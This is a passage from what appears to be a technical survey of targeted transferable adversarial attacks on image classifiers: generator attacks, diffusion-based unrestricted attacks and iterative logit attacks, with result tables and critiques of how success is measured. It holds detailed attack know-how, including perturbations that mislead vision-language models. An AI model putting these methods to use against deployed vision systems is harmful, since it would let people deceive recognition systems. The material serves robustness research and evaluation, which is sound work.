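Both methods trained on the same 200 classes with a budget of 16. The table gives targeted success with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

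| Victim | GAKer, 200 trained classes | GAKer, 800 held-out classes | CD-MTA, 800 held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | 96.6% | 41.7% | 63.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 83.4% | 23.1% | 56.9% |
| VGG19 | 82.2% | 26.0% | 33.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 82.0% | 23.8% | 34.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 34.3% | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| ViT | 20.8% | 1.4% | 8.9% |
| DeiT, another transformer | 50.3% | 5.0% | 15.1% |

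GAKer loses most of its success on held-out classes, and much of that loss already appears on the surrogate, where more than half of the attacks failed. The attacks also transferred less well. The success rate on DenseNet-121 was 85% of the surrogate's for trained classes and 57% for held-out ones. Some of the gap between trained and held-out classes may come from the example images. GAKer used the single clearest training photograph for each trained class, but a random one of ten clear validation photographs for each held-out class.

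Success also varies widely between held-out classes. *Any Target Can be Offense* states that success on the surrogate exceeds 50% for most of them. If so, the remaining classes must average less than 34%, since the overall average is 41.7%.

GAKer's perturbations also affected Qwen-VL and LLaVA, two models that answer questions about pictures. When asked whether a held-out target class was in the image, they answered yes for 52.6% and 56.5% of perturbed images, respectively, compared with 8.2% and 7.0% of clean ones. The rates for perturbed images are higher than the 41.7% on the surrogate, so a yes-or-no question is evidently an easier test than a choice among 1,000 classes. The models also answered yes for 12.5% and 13.9% of images perturbed by C-GSP, even though its perturbations contain no information about a held-out target.

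Gonçalves and colleagues report no success rate for CD-MTA on its trained classes, so the gap between trained and untrained classes can't be calculated. To measure overfitting, they instead perturbed 40,000 images towards held-out classes, kept the misclassified ones and counted how many were assigned to one of the 200 trained classes. The share was about 30% for GAKer and CGNC and about 20% for CD-MTA. Random noise also gave about 20%, as would an even spread over 1,000 classes.

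The result depends on whether "misclassified" includes images that reached their held-out target. If it does, a successful attack will automatically have a low share of images in trained classes. For example, if 40% of the images hit the target and the rest spread evenly over the other classes, only 12% would land in trained classes, so a measured 20% would suggest overfitting. Counting only the images that missed their target would remove this ambiguity.

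CD-MTA's lead over GAKer is probably real, and with VGG19 as the surrogate it is larger than Gonçalves and colleagues' table shows. They list GAKer at 2.3% on ViT and 10.2% on DeiT, but the correct figures are 0.5% and 2.6%. The listed figures are GAKer's result on CLIP and its average over eight networks.

The ImageNet test is still a test of held-out classes for both methods. CD-MTA doesn't use the surrogate during the attack, but its training loss uses middle-layer features of a ResNet-50 that had learned all 1,000 classes. Neither paper ran a clean test of classes unknown to the surrogate, which would train the surrogate on only the 200 classes and the victim on all 1,000.

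If the surrogate has the target class, the attacker can also use SU, a simpler iterative attack that optimises the image together with random crops of it. SU reached 81.2% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 on the 200 trained classes. It does not depend on a generator's training, so it should do roughly as well on the other 800, far above either generator. A generator's advantage on held-out classes is mostly speed.

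### Seven other datasets

Copying an image of the target class is useful when that class comes from another dataset, because the surrogate may have no label to aim at. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* demonstrates that targeted feature attacks can transfer between networks without shared labels. Gonçalves and colleagues trained CD-MTA on ImageNet and attacked victims trained on seven other datasets. Three are fine-grained, covering bird species, aircraft types and car models. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 contain small photographs of everyday things, and SVHN contains house-number digits. For each attack, the generator received one example from the dataset's evaluation images. Gonçalves and colleagues compare this with an attacker who wants to impersonate someone to a face recognition system and will surely have at least one photograph of that person.

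The table shows results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The victims for birds, aircraft and cars are also ResNet-50s, trained on those datasets.

| Victim's dataset | Even guessing | CGNC | GAKer | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (200 classes) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| Aircraft (100) | 1% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 13.4% |
| Cars (196) | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 8.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 9.9% | 3.6% | 11.8% |
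| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.0% |
| STL-10 | 10% | 10.2% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| SVHN | 10% | 9.9% | 2.0% | 19.3% |

The guessing rate over ten classes is 10%, the average for an attack that sends every image to the same class whatever the target. CD-MTA's 11.8% on CIFAR-10 is therefore little evidence of targeted transfer, and on STL-10 it did worse than guessing. A rate can fall below 10% because an image that keeps its own label never counts as a hit when the target is a different class. On birds, aircraft and cars, CD-MTA's success rates are 13 to 18 times the guessing rate, and it reached 8.4% to 21.1% against two other victim networks per dataset. These results show real but modest targeted transfer.

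GAKer reached 23.8% on DenseNet-121 for held-out ImageNet classes but about 1% on birds, which supports the suspicion about its surrogate. The drop may also come from GAKer's use of the surrogate's last features, which CD-MTA does not use and which probably suit other datasets less.

The best results come from the datasets closest to ImageNet, which has dozens of bird classes and several kinds of cars and aircraft. ResNet-50 has presumably learned features for beaks, wheels and wings, even though it wasn't trained on the victim's exact labels. House numbers are the least like ImageNet, and on them CD-MTA succeeded about twice as often as chance. Training against three surrogates at once added about 5 points on birds, aircraft and cars, and 10 points on held-out ImageNet classes.

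Gonçalves and colleagues left out an important comparison, with LOTS or the Activation Attack. They excluded other methods as unable to target a class absent from training. That is true of generators that rely on class labels, but LOTS and the Activation Attack can target any image. Running one of them on the same example images would show whether a trained generator copies features better than plain gradient steps do.

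### Class concepts or copied features

Success on unseen classes could mean that the generator has learned something general about classes, so that it can pick out from a single photograph the features that define a parachute. Or it could have learned only to transplant the features of any picture, whether or not they matter to the class.

The results for GAKer suggest that it partly copies features from the example image and partly relies on patterns stored during training. If it only copied, it would do equally well on trained and held-out classes, so the large gap means that it also stored patterns for its 200 training classes. For those classes, the example image acts as a label. GAKer did poorly on held-out classes when trained on only 10 or 50 classes, but reached 49.5% on the surrogate when trained on 500. Training on more classes makes it harder to store a pattern for each one, and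 also makes it easier to find a rule that works for all of them.

Most of the evidence suggests that CD-MTA transplants features from the example. Its losses don't use classes, its perturbed feature maps line up with the example's layout, and it has some success with aircraft types that its training labels didn't distinguish.

Feature copying also works without class labels. In *AnyAttack*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained a generator on LAION-400M, a large collection of web images. It receives CLIP's embedding of a picture and returns a perturbation meant to give an unrelated image the same embedding. They fine-tuned the generator on captioned photographs and attacked a larger CLIP network. That network ranked a caption of the target picture first for 4.8% of the perturbed images, or 12.0% when the fine-tuning used more surrogates. The rate for the older AttackVLM was 0.2% to 0.4%.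 *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) uses a single "threat image" as the target instead of a class. Its generator moves the features of every input towards that image's features, whatever classifier someone later builds on them.

A copy of one target can miss the concept it stands for. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*, studied networks that, like CLIP, place pictures and text in one space. An image optimised to match "A photo of an elephant" ranked first for that phrase and dropped sharply for "A walking elephant". Images optimised towards another image did poorly when the test used text. Their remedy is to aim at many examples of the target together, and a short identity explains what this does. For a point $v$ and random targets $y$,

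$$\mathbb{E}_y \lVert v - y \rVert^2 = \lVert v - \mathbb{E}[y] \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Var}[y]$$

The last term does not depend on $v$, so aiming at many targets is equivalent to aiming at their average. If a generator received the averaged features of ten parachute photographs, most of the lake's contribution would average out. A large improvement over using a single photograph would show that the generator had been copying the lake along with the parachute.

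Misleading example images would test more directly whether the generator extracts the target concept or transplants features from the examples. The examples could be photographs of parachutes that the surrogate classifies correctly but the victim classifies as something else, such as balloons. If the generator extracts the concept from the surrogate's features, it should add typical parachute patterns, and the victim should classify the result as a parachute. If it transplants features, it should reproduce whatever caused the victim's error, so the victim should often classify the result as a balloon. The control would be ordinary parachute photographs that both networks classify correctly.

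None of the three papers on GAKer, the Semantic Injection Module and CD-MTA tested a guide image's appearance against its class, and it seems that nobody else has. *Any Target Can be Offense* ran a similar experiment, in which blurred or occluded pictures lowered success, but these were training images. *AIM* compares guide images picked at random, by CLIP and by hand, but only to see which works best.

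## Diffusion models as a source of natural-looking targeted images

Nearly every attack described so far limits how far each pixel value may move. The limit is easy to enforce, but it fits human vision poorly. Raising every pixel value in a dog photograph by 40 makes the photograph look brighter but still natural, yet it exceeds a limit of 16. Random noise of plus or minus 16 stays within that limit but looks wrong at once. Some attacks therefore drop the pixel limit and rely on a generative model to keep the image natural. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes the aim as a large, visible change that makes the classifier err but does not affect what a person recognises in the image.

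### What a diffusion model contributes

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training, a fixed procedure adds random noise to photographs in many small steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to predict the noise present at each step. To generate an image, the user starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, often with a text prompt to steer it. Stable Diffusion, which most of these attacks use, works on a compressed version of the image, the latent code, which a decoder turns into pixels. Some sampling procedures add no randomness after the starting noise, so one can also run them approximately backwards, a process called inversion, to turn a photograph into a noisy code that leads back to the same photograph.

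A generative prior is the probability that such a model gives to different images, high for ordinary ones and low for odd ones. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, treat an attack as drawing an image from a product of two distributions:

$$p_{adv}(x) \propto e^{-c\,J(x,\,y^*)} \cdot p_{dis}(x)$$

The first factor is large when the attacked network's loss $J$ for the target class is small, and $c$ sets its weight. The second factor, $p_{dis}$, is large when $x$ is close to the original photograph. Under a pixel budget, $p_{dis}$ is constant inside a box around the photograph and zero outside it. A generative prior replaces the box with the distribution of a model fitted around the original. Under this distribution, a sunnier picture of the dog can be likely, while a noisy one is very unlikely.

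Four designs use a prior in different ways. Of the five transfer methods described below, only DiffAttack and Dual-Flow have targeted transfer results. The papers on the other three count any wrong answer as a success. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) attributes this common practice to the very low success of targeted transfer.

### Optimising the latent code of a photograph

*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces DiffAttack, which perturbs the latent code. The decoder then generates the pixels from that code.

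1. Compress the photograph and run Stable Diffusion backwards for 5 of its 20 steps, which gives a partly noisy code.
2. Denoise the code into an image again, with the name of the true class as the prompt.
3. Run the image through the surrogate and compute the classification loss.
4. Compare the diffusion model's self-attention maps, which record how strongly parts of the image relate to one another, with those of an untouched copy of the code. Penalising the difference keeps the dog's outline in place.
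5. Send the gradient back through the surrogate and the denoising steps, and update the code. Repeat 30 times.

The image can drift further with more backward steps. Chen and colleagues measure image quality with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares a set of images with real photographs. A lower score means a closer match. Their 1,000 clean photographs scored 57.8. Without the outline penalty, attacked images scored 66.7 after 5 backward steps and 97.9 after 10.

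DiffAttack was designed for untargeted attacks and includes an extra loss term that spreads the diffusion model's attention to the word "dog" evenly over the picture. Chen and colleagues removed that term to test targeted attacks, with VGG-19 as the surrogate. The attack succeeded on 61.4% of images on VGG-19 but on an average of 0.1% across ten victim models. Raising the learning rate tenfold increased these rates to 99.8% and 3.7%, but also raised the FID from 74.7 to 147.2. The highest success rate on a victim model was 6.3%, on the convolutional network ConvNeXt.

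The paper's appendix defines the success rate in this table as 100% minus accuracy, or the error rate. That cannot be right, because ViT misclassified 6.3% of the clean images, yet some of its entries in the table are 0.0%. The figures must be the percentage of images classified as the target class.

Five pixel attacks in the same test averaged 0.1% to 0.6%, so DiffAttack at the higher learning rate outperformed them, though with far worse images. But the pixel attacks seem to have had only ten steps each, and VGG-19 is a poor surrogate, so we can infer little from the test about how well a stronger targeted version would do. DiffAttack also takes about 30 seconds and 14 gigabytes of graphics memory per image, while the momentum attack takes 0.2 seconds.

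Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, leave out the denoising and use only Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder. They optimise the image's latent code for 150 steps, average the loss over random resizings and crops, and smooth the change to the code every ten steps. They argue that the decoder turns small changes in the code into smooth, large-scale changes in the image, which different networks process more similarly than fine noise. They test only untargeted attacks. Attacks optimised on ResNet-50 produced an average error rate of 89.9% over nine networks, including ResNet-50 itself, against 51.1% for DiffAttack.

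The attack has a stated budget of 16, but the budget is soft. The loss adds ten times the average amount by which pixel values, on a scale of 0 to 1, exceed it. If every value exceeded the budget by 10 levels out of 255, the penalty would be 0.39. Lowering the surrogate's probability for the true class from 1% to 0.5% reduces the loss by 0.69, so the attack can lower its total loss by exceeding the budget. The attack also returns the decoded image without clipping, so its figures are not strictly comparable with those of clipped attacks.

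### Steering the model while it generates

*AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023) starts from noise instead of a photograph. The attacker picks the class that people should see, such as "mushroom", and the target class $y_a$ that the classifier $f$ should predict.

1. Draw random noise $x_T$.
2. Remove one step's worth of noise, with the diffusion model conditioned on "mushroom". This gives $x_{t-1}$.
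3. Move the result a little towards the target class, $x^*_{t-1} = x_{t-1} + \sigma_t^2\, s\, \nabla \log p_f(y_a \mid x_{t-1})$.
4. Repeat both until the image is clean, and keep it if $f$ assigns it to the target.
5. Add the gradient for the finished image to the starting noise and begin again, up to five rounds on ImageNet.

The formula in the third step follows from Bayes' rule. An ordinary step draws $x$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Conditioning on the target multiplies this density by $p_f(y_a \mid x)$, whose logarithm is roughly a straight line near $\mu$, with slope $g$. Adding the exponents and completing the square gives

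$$-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + g\,(x-\mu) = -\frac{(x-\mu-\sigma^2 g)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{const}$$

This is the same normal distribution with its mean shifted by $\sigma^2 g$. The scale $s$, which Dai and colleagues set to 0.7 on ImageNet, controls the size of the shift. A classifier's predictions are unreliable when the image is mostly noise, so the gradient helps only in the later steps.

AdvDiff is a targeted attack, but Dai and colleagues count any misclassification as a success. When ResNet-50 guided the sampling, it misclassified 99.8% of the images, while ResNet-152 misclassified 20.5% and Inception-v3 14.9%. The targeted transfer rates to those two other networks therefore cannot have been higher than 20.5% and 14.9%. An untargeted version, which steers away from "mushroom", raised the misclassification rates on the same two networks to 52.0% and 42.7%, but its FID was worse (22.8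 against 16.2).

### Editing the content of a photograph

The Adversarial Content Attack starts from a photograph and lets its colour, texture and shape all change. In *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier unbounded attacks for changing only one property, usually colour, which leaves most of the possible changes unused.

1. A captioning network describes the photograph.
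2. Stable Diffusion runs backwards under that caption, and the attacker records the latent code at each step.
3. The model runs forwards again, and the attacker adjusts its "empty prompt" at every step until the codes match the recorded ones.
4. The attacker repeatedly moves the latent code in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss.

The third step is necessary because Stable Diffusion exaggerates the effect of a prompt. It takes 7.5 times the noise predicted with the caption and subtracts 6.5 times the noise predicted with the empty prompt. An error of 0.01 in the captioned prediction becomes 0.075, and such errors build up until the dog no longer looks like the original.

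The only constraint in the objective is that the image "is natural", which no formula defines. The attack relies on the diffusion model's training to make images look natural. The objective is also untargeted. The reported gains over earlier attacks, 13.3% to 50.4% on average for ordinary networks, are measured by counting any wrong answer as a success, so they are not evidence of targeted transfer.

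Zhang and colleagues depart further from the original photograph by replacing it with a concept, such as one particular corgi. They fine-tune a larger Stable Diffusion model on a few pictures of the dog and have the language model GPT-4o write prompts that put it in new places and poses. The enlarged collection defines $p_{dis}$. The attack is targeted, but it uses the gradients of the network it is meant to fool, so its success does not measure transfer.

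### Training a flow model as the perturbation generator

Dual-Flow uses the diffusion model itself as the generator, whereas TGAF takes only its description of the target class from one. Dual-Flow also keeps the usual budget of 16. It treats generation as movement along a path, with a velocity function $v(x, t)$ that gives the direction and speed at which every value should change at time $t$. Following this function in small steps moves a photograph towards noise or back.

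1. Follow the pretrained model's velocity for six steps, a quarter of the way towards noise.
2. Follow a second velocity function $v_\theta$ for six steps back. It is a copy of the first with a small set of extra trained weights, and it receives the target class $c$ as a CLIP text embedding.
3. Clip the result to the budget around the photograph.

Only the extra weights need training. At each step back, the method extrapolates in a straight line to a finished image:

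$$\hat{x}_0 = x_t - v_\theta(x_t, t, c)\; t$$

It clips this estimate, runs it through the frozen surrogate and updates the weights to lower the cross-entropy for the target. Each step therefore learns from the image as the earlier steps left it. Training took 50,000 steps with a batch size of eight, or about 400,000 images if each step used one batch. CGNC used 12 million images, in ten passes over ImageNet. Pretraining probably made much of that training unnecessary.

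Dual-Flow's average in the eight-class test was well above CGNC's, and its lead is largest on networks that are hard to attack. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Dual-Flow reached 77.1% on ResNet-152, against 42.5% for CGNC. On six networks hardened by adversarial training, stylised images or heavy augmentation, Dual-Flow averaged 62.3% and CGNC 28.6%. On a ResNet-50 trained only on stylised images, Dual-Flow reached 45.9% and CGNC 8.9%. Dual-Flow did slightly worse than CGNC on the surrogate itself, at 90.1% against 96.0%, which suggests that it overfits less.

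Chen and colleagues also trained a version of Dual-Flow with a penalty for leaving the pretrained model's own path. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the average success rate on six victims fell from 70.8% to 56.1%. So the attack works better when it is free to move away from the original image before clipping. Clipping also takes the image off the path, so the result may not be natural under the pretrained model's distribution. In Dual-Flow, the pretrained model shapes the pattern that the attack adds, while the pixel budget keeps the original object recognizable.

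### When the victim is right

In the same experiments, Chen and colleagues also tested images without the perturbation budget. They gave classifiers the images from Dual-Flow's second step before clipping and, separately, the perturbation alone, stretched to the full range of pixel values. The table gives the share of each that was assigned to the target class, averaged over the six victim networks.

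| Surrogate | Clipped image | Image before clipping | Perturbation alone | CGNC's perturbation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 74.0% | 94.3% | 72.0% | 13.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 70.8% | 94.7% | 73.1% | 30.4% |

The unclipped images keep little more of the photograph than its layout and colours, and Chen and colleagues themselves describe them as semantically very close to the target class. If a dog has been turned into a parachute, a network that classifies the image as "parachute" is correct. An attack without a pixel bound can always succeed by replacing the original object with the target. The figures before clipping should be read with this in mind, although they would be among the best targeted transfer rates in this literature if treated as the results of an unbounded attack.

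The product of distributions explains why this outcome is hard to avoid. Zhang and colleagues note that robust classifiers give their highest scores to images that really look like the target. For a single dog photograph, the two distributions therefore overlap very little, and images that the classifier assigns to the target class tend to no longer show the dog.

Their remedy is to widen $p_{dis}$ from one photograph to a concept, and they prove that this brings the two distributions closer. If $p_{dis}$ is proportional to $e^{-\beta D}$, where $D$ is the distance from the concept's centre and a smaller $\beta$ means a wider distribution, then the divergence between the classifier's distribution $p$ and $p_{dis}$ changes at the rate

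$$\frac{d}{d\beta} D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{dis}) = \mathbb{E}_{p}[D] - \mathbb{E}_{p_{dis}}[D]$$

The images that the classifier scores highest are further from the dog than typical dog images are, so the right-hand side is positive and widening reduces the divergence.

The theorem does not establish whether the wider distribution still contains only dogs. Suppose a single feature is 0 for a typical dog and 4 for a typical parachute, and both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Their product peaks at 2. If the attacker doubles the dog distribution's standard deviation, the peak moves to 3.2, much nearer to the parachute. Whether a picture at 3.2 shows a dog depends on whether real dogs vary that much. For the corgi, the fine-tuned model has to ensure that the picture still shows a dog.

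As a further safeguard, Zhang and colleagues draw many images and rank them by how highly the classifier places the target class. In a tie, the cautious version of their rule takes the image with the lowest target probability, on the assumption that high confidence in the target is a sign that the corgi is disappearing. This rule is awkward for transfer, since generators trained to widen their margin on the surrogate transferred better. An unbounded attacker may therefore have to choose between an image that transfers and one that still shows the original object.

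### How researchers check the label

The most direct check is to ask people. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), which presented an early attack of this kind, had annotators label 100 images for each pair of source and target classes. Its transfer test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, used only the images that annotators had confirmed. Other classifiers' accuracy fell from 95.8–99.5% to 63.0–84.9%, a drop that includes errors of any kind, not only predictions of the target class.

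Dai and colleagues showed 20 people 50 images from each of two attacks, AdvDiff and a 2018 attack that uses a generative adversarial network, and asked them to spot digits that had turned into the target. The participants flagged an image in 102 of 1,000 judgements for AdvDiff and 425 of 1,000 for the 2018 attack. AdvDiff fooled one small network with 94.2% of its images, and the 2018 attack with 88.5%. If altered digits were as common among these successes as among the images people judged, about 85% of AdvDiff's images and 51% of the 2018 attack's would have caused real errors.

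Human judges can label digits easily, but on ImageNet they would have to tell apart many breeds of dog. They would also have to say separately whether they see the source object and whether they see the target, because a picture can contain both. For example, an image of a dog under a parachute still shows the dog, but "parachute" is also a defensible label.

Similarity scores are cheaper, but most of them do not measure the label at all. FID passes two sets of images through an Inception network and compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the resulting features:

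$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_a - \mu_r \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_a + \Sigma_r - 2(\Sigma_a \Sigma_r)^{1/2}\big)$$

FID never compares an image with its own original, so an attack that turned every dog into a perfect parachute and every parachute into a perfect dog would leave the FID of a balanced set about the same. The Inception Score is an older measure that uses predictions from the same Inception network. Dai and colleagues noticed that images that fool this network lower the score, however good they look.

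Other measures compare pairs of images. LPIPS computes the distance between their feature maps in a trained network, and SSIM compares their brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch, giving identical images a score of 1. Both can show that a picture of a dog has changed a lot, but they can show a large change even when the dog is only in a new pose. They also need an original image to compare against, and an image generated from noise has none.

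Dai and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.96 for AdvDiff and 0.21 for AutoAttack, a standard set of pixel attacks with a budget of 8. Noise of plus or minus 8 does the most visible damage on a perfectly flat patch, and even there the SSIM is about 0.48. The average of 0.21 was therefore probably calculated with a different reference image. BRISQUE and TReS need no reference, but they measure only how good a picture looks, so a sharp picture of a parachute scores well.

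Labeling the images with a classifier that played no part in the attack is an unreliable check, because transfer attacks are designed to fool such classifiers. If a new network assigns "parachute" to an altered dog, the attack may have transferred, or the picture may now show a parachute. Chen and colleagues treat agreement among many networks as confirmation that Dual-Flow's unclipped images resemble the target, while the same agreement on clipped images counts as successful transfer. The check becomes less informative as attacks transfer better. CLIP would be a doubtful choice for checking Dual-Flow's images in particular, since the generator receives its target classes from CLIP.

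### Why the success rates do not share a scale

Dai and colleagues decline to compare their method directly with pixel attacks, because a perturbed photograph has a known true label and a generated image does not. Comparison is also difficult without a limit on how much the image may change. An attack can then succeed more often by distorting the image more, as DiffAttack did when a higher learning rate raised its success rate from 0.1% to 3.7%. A ranking would mostly reflect how much distortion each team accepted.

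A bounded attack also has to work on the photographs in the test set. AdvDiff instead makes its own images and can restart from altered noise, and Zhang and colleagues draw many candidates and select one. If a single draw fools the attacked network 40% of the time, five independent draws produce at least one success 92% of the time. The attacker can check whether a draw succeeded only on a network they can query, so repeated draws inflate the success rate on the attacked network more than on a hidden victim.

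A common scale would count an attempt as a success only if the victim assigns the target class and people see the source object but not the target. Dual-Flow's images have a 94.3% success rate before clipping, but this would drop to about 47% if viewers saw only the source object in half of the successful ones. The clipped images would stay near 74.0% as long as viewers saw only the source object in them.

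## Generators and iterative attacks under the same conditions

In its first tests, TTP far outperformed iterative attacks, but those attacks had been stopped too early. With more steps and a better loss, iterative attacks roughly match TTP at the usual perturbation budget and beat it at a smaller one. It is less clear whether the best generators still beat the best iterative attacks, because published comparisons seldom test both under the same conditions.

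### What has to be equal

Even on the same victims and test images, two attacks can have very different success rates for reasons unrelated to their design. Six conditions matter most:

- The surrogate must be the same network with the same weights. Most direct comparisons use ResNet-50, which suits iterative attacks. From VGG16 to ResNet-50, the strongest iterative attack that Zhao and colleagues tested succeeded on only 11.2% of images, whereas TTP reached 45.9% from the closely related VGG19.
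- The perturbation budget must be the same, and the attacks should ideally use it to the same extent. Iterative attacks push almost every pixel value to the edge of the budget, while generators leave many values well inside it.
- The target classes must be equally hard. Zhao and colleagues found that cross-entropy beat their own logit loss by 89.9% to 83.8% when the target was the class ranked second for the clean image. When it was the class ranked last, cross-entropy lost by 25.1% to 52.8%.
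- The attackers must have the same data. TTP trains on photographs from the dataset that the victims also learned from, while most iterative attacks need only the image under attack.
- Iterative attacks must run until more steps no longer help. In one test with several surrogates, the Poincaré and triplet loss led cross-entropy by 56.8% to 51.6% after 20 steps and trailed it by 84.4% to 87.7% after 100.
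- Compute must be comparable. That means counting the hours a generator trains, and every extra copy of the image that an iterative attack processes at each step.

### The logit attack with 300 steps

The logit attack of Zhao and colleagues runs the momentum attack for 300 steps of size 2 with the loss $L = -z_{y^*}$, the negative of the target logit. The gradient of this loss with respect to the target logit is always −1, so it does not shrink as the gradient of cross-entropy does. The attack also resizes and pads the image at random before each gradient calculation and smooths each gradient with a 5 by 5 filter. Of these additions, the random resizing mattered most. Momentum or smoothing alone left targeted transfer about as poor as before.

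The table gives targeted success from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 for 1,000 images with assigned target classes and a perturbation budget of 16. The attacks used resizing, smoothing and momentum with all three losses.

| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| Poincaré and triplet | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
| Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |

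Earlier studies usually allowed at most 20 steps, and at that point the three losses are within three points of each other. By 300 steps the logit loss leads cross-entropy by 30 points, so the short runs underestimated how well iterative attacks can do and didn't show which of them is best.

Zhao and colleagues compared the logit attack with TTP on ten target classes. Both attacks used the same surrogates, either ResNet-50 alone or four ResNets of different depths. TTP used the surrogates to train its generators, while the logit attack took its gradients directly from them.

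| Budget | Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG16 | DenseNet-121, four surrogates | VGG16, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | TTP | 79.6% | 78.6% | 92.9% | 89.6% |
| 16 | Logit, 300 steps | 75.9% | 72.5% | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| 8 | TTP | 37.5% | 46.7% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| 8 | Logit, 300 steps | 44.5% | 46.8% | 92.6% | 87.0% |

With one surrogate, TTP leads the logit attack by four to six points at a budget of 16. At a budget of 8, the logit attack is ahead on DenseNet-121 and level with TTP on VGG16. With four surrogates, the logit attack leads in every case, by more than 20 points at a budget of 8.

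Extra surrogates may help TTP less than they help iterative attacks because TTP is trained on many images, while an iterative attack uses only one. Zhao and colleagues attribute the result at the smaller budget to TTP's reliance on recognisable patterns of the target class, which are hard to produce with a small perturbation.

But the generators may also have been at a disadvantage at the smaller budget because they were trained for a larger one. Naseer and colleagues trained them for a budget of 16, and Zhao and colleagues do not mention training new ones for 8. Suppose a generator has learned to lighten one pixel by 10 and its neighbour by 20. Clipping at 16 leaves changes of 10 and 16, which preserves some of the difference, but clipping at 8 makes both changes 8. The logit attack computes a new gradient after every clipping, so it can adapt to any budget. Testing generators trained for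 a budget of 8 would show how much of TTP's drop is due to this mismatch.

### Unbounded images and FDA

Zhao and colleagues could not run FDA, the attack that models the target class with auxiliary classifiers, because its code was not public, so they compared it with their own attacks in the one setting where they could copy its procedure. Each attack started from random noise instead of a photograph and could change the pixels without limit. They made 4,000 images this way, each aimed at a random class, with the same number of steps as FDA.

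| Attack | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, four layers and output term | 65.8% | 48.1% |
| Cross-entropy | 69.3% | 54.1% |
| Poincaré and triplet | 88.1% | 67.8% |
| Logit | 84.1% | 74.2% |

All three simple attacks did better than FDA without training any classifiers. However, FDA's figures come from its own paper, so the images and random targets differed, and the copies of the networks may have too. The simple attacks also used random resizing, which can matter more than the loss. They had no original photograph and no limit on changes, so they did not have to overcome a photograph's existing features while changing each value by at most 16. The test is reasonable evidence that auxiliary classifiers are unnecessary for making patterns that other networks recognise, but weaker evidence about how FDA would compare on real photographs if it also had 300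 steps.

### Fine-tuning and attacking every region

The iterative attacks improved further. Zeng and colleagues compared TTP with attacks that end with a short fine-tuning run in feature space and average the images produced along the way. They downloaded the ten TTP generators that Naseer and colleagues had released and trained one C-GSP generator for the same ten classes. All the attacks used ResNet-50 as the source network.

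At a budget of 16, TTP averaged 64.9% over three victim networks, and the fine-tuned logit attack averaged 59.1%. Nearly all of that lead came from Inception-v3, where TTP reached 39.8% and the logit attack 23.2%. On DenseNet-121 and VGG16, the two were within a point of each other. At a budget of 8, the logit attack averaged slightly more than TTP, 30.6% against 29.5%. C-GSP fell from 51.5% at a budget of 16 to 6.3% at 8, a much steeper drop than TTP's. It was probably also tuned to the larger budget, though the comparison doesn't include enough information to check.

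The same team's *Everywhere Attack* builds on the observation that networks rely on different parts of an image to recognise the target class. If the target is "parachute", and the attack adds parachute features only in the lower left corner because the surrogate relies on that area, it fails on a victim that relies on the upper right. *Everywhere Attack* therefore adds target features throughout the image. At each step it divides the image into 16 blocks, picks nine at random and pastes each onto a separate blank image. It then optimises the nine partial images and the full image towards the same target. The method works with any iterative attack.

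The next table compares the two papers' results at a budget of 16, averaged over the ten target classes. Both papers give the same figures for TTP and C-GSP.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | VGG16 | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-GSP | 30.1% | 67.5% | 57.0% | 34.4% |
| TTP | 39.8% | 79.5% | 75.4% | 44.6% |
| Logit, fine-tuned | 23.2% | 78.8% | 75.2% | not tested |
| Logit, every region | 22.8% | 83.1% | 74.0% | 35.8% |
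| Clean Feature Mixup, every region | 59.0% | 93.7% | 90.0% | 59.3% |

Only the attack in the last row, which combines the new scheme with Clean Feature Mixup, beats TTP on all four victims. Clean Feature Mixup blends the features of clean images into the surrogate's features during the attack. On Swin, a transformer, the logit attack trails TTP by nine points even with the new scheme. M3D, the generator with two surrogates trained to disagree, was already stronger than TTP, but the table leaves it out.

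The methods also differ in compute. The Everywhere scheme uses ten images per step, so 200 steps take 2,000 passes through the surrogate for each photograph, ten times as many as the plain logit attack. Extra passes help on their own. *S4ST* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested seven ways of randomly altering the image. For these seven, averaging the gradient over ten altered copies at each step raised average success on transformers by 9 to 21 points. Some of the Everywhere scheme's gain may therefore come from averaging more gradients, whichever regions they cover.

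### Choosing the strongest iterative attack

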